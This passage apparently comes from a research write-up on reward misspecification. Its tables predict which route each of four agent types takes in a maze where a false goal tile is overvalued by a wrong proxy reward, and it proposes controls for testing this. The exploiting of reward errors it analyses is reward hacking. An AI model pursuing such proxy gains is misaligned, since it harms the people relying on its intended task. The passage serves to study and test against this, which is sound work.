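- A false goal, 4 steps from the start, ends the episode with a true return of −100. With a correct proxy, the agent sees this loss. With the wrong proxy, the tile pays 16 like the real goal, so the agent sees a return of 12.

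The table shows the predicted behaviour of four agents, with their average true returns in brackets. The quantilizer has q = 0.1 and ranks whole routes by average return. Its base distribution assigns 60% probability to the short route, 39% to the long route and 1% to the false goal. The reward-averse agent works like BROIL with λ = 0 and α = 0.05. It averages over luck but is averse to uncertainty about the reward, and it assigns a 10% probability to the false goal being worth −100 even when the proxy reward there is 12.

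| Agent | No guard, correct proxy | Possible guard, correct proxy | No guard, wrong proxy | Possible guard, wrong proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average maximiser | Short (10) | Short (3.6) | False goal (−100) | False goal (−100) |
| CVaR agent, α = 0.05 | Short (10) | Long (−4) | False goal (−100) | False goal (−100) |
| Quantilizer | Short (10) | Short (3.6) | Short 90%, false goal 10% (−1) | Short 90%, false goal 10% (−6.8) |
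| Reward-averse agent | Short (10) | Short (3.6) | Short (10) | Short (3.6) |

The CVaR agent differs from the average maximiser only when a guard may appear and the proxy is correct. The reward-averse agent ignores the risk from the guard but avoids the false goal. It would go to the false goal too if its designer hadn't considered that the tile might be harmful.

The test also needs false goals with different proxy returns, because testing only one could give a misleading result. The next table shows the predicted choices when the proxy is wrong.

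| Proxy return at the false goal | Average maximiser, no guard | CVaR agent, no guard | Average maximiser, possible guard | CVaR agent, possible guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | False goal | False goal | False goal | False goal |
| 0 | Short | Short | Short | False goal |
| 20 (90%) or −60 (10%) | False goal | Short | False goal | Long |

If the false goal always returns 0, the average maximiser ignores it in both mazes. The CVaR agent ignores it only when there is no guard. When there may be a guard, the short route is too risky for the CVaR agent, and it prefers the false goal's certain 0 to the long route's −4. Adding a source of bad luck therefore makes the CVaR agent exploit an error it would otherwise ignore.

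If the false goal's proxy return is risky, only the CVaR agent avoids that goal. An experimenter who tested only this case would conclude that risk aversion protects against wrong rewards.

These predictions apply to agents that have found the best policy for their objective, which a trained agent may not have done. If the standard CVaR policy gradient failed here as it did in the original maze, it would avoid the false goal and get a true return of −32, so a failure to learn could look like robustness to a wrong reward. The route records and the α = 1 control described earlier would help distinguish the two.

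Moving the false goal to a part of the maze that agents rarely visit would test the best case for carry-over. A CVaR agent that predicts a distribution of returns might avoid the false goal at first because its predictions there vary widely. If the false goal always gives the same reward, those predictions should settle near that value with experience, and the agent should then start going there. If the agent still avoided the false goal after many visits, but the same algorithm at α = 1 didn't, that would be evidence of carry-over that the dual form doesn't explain.
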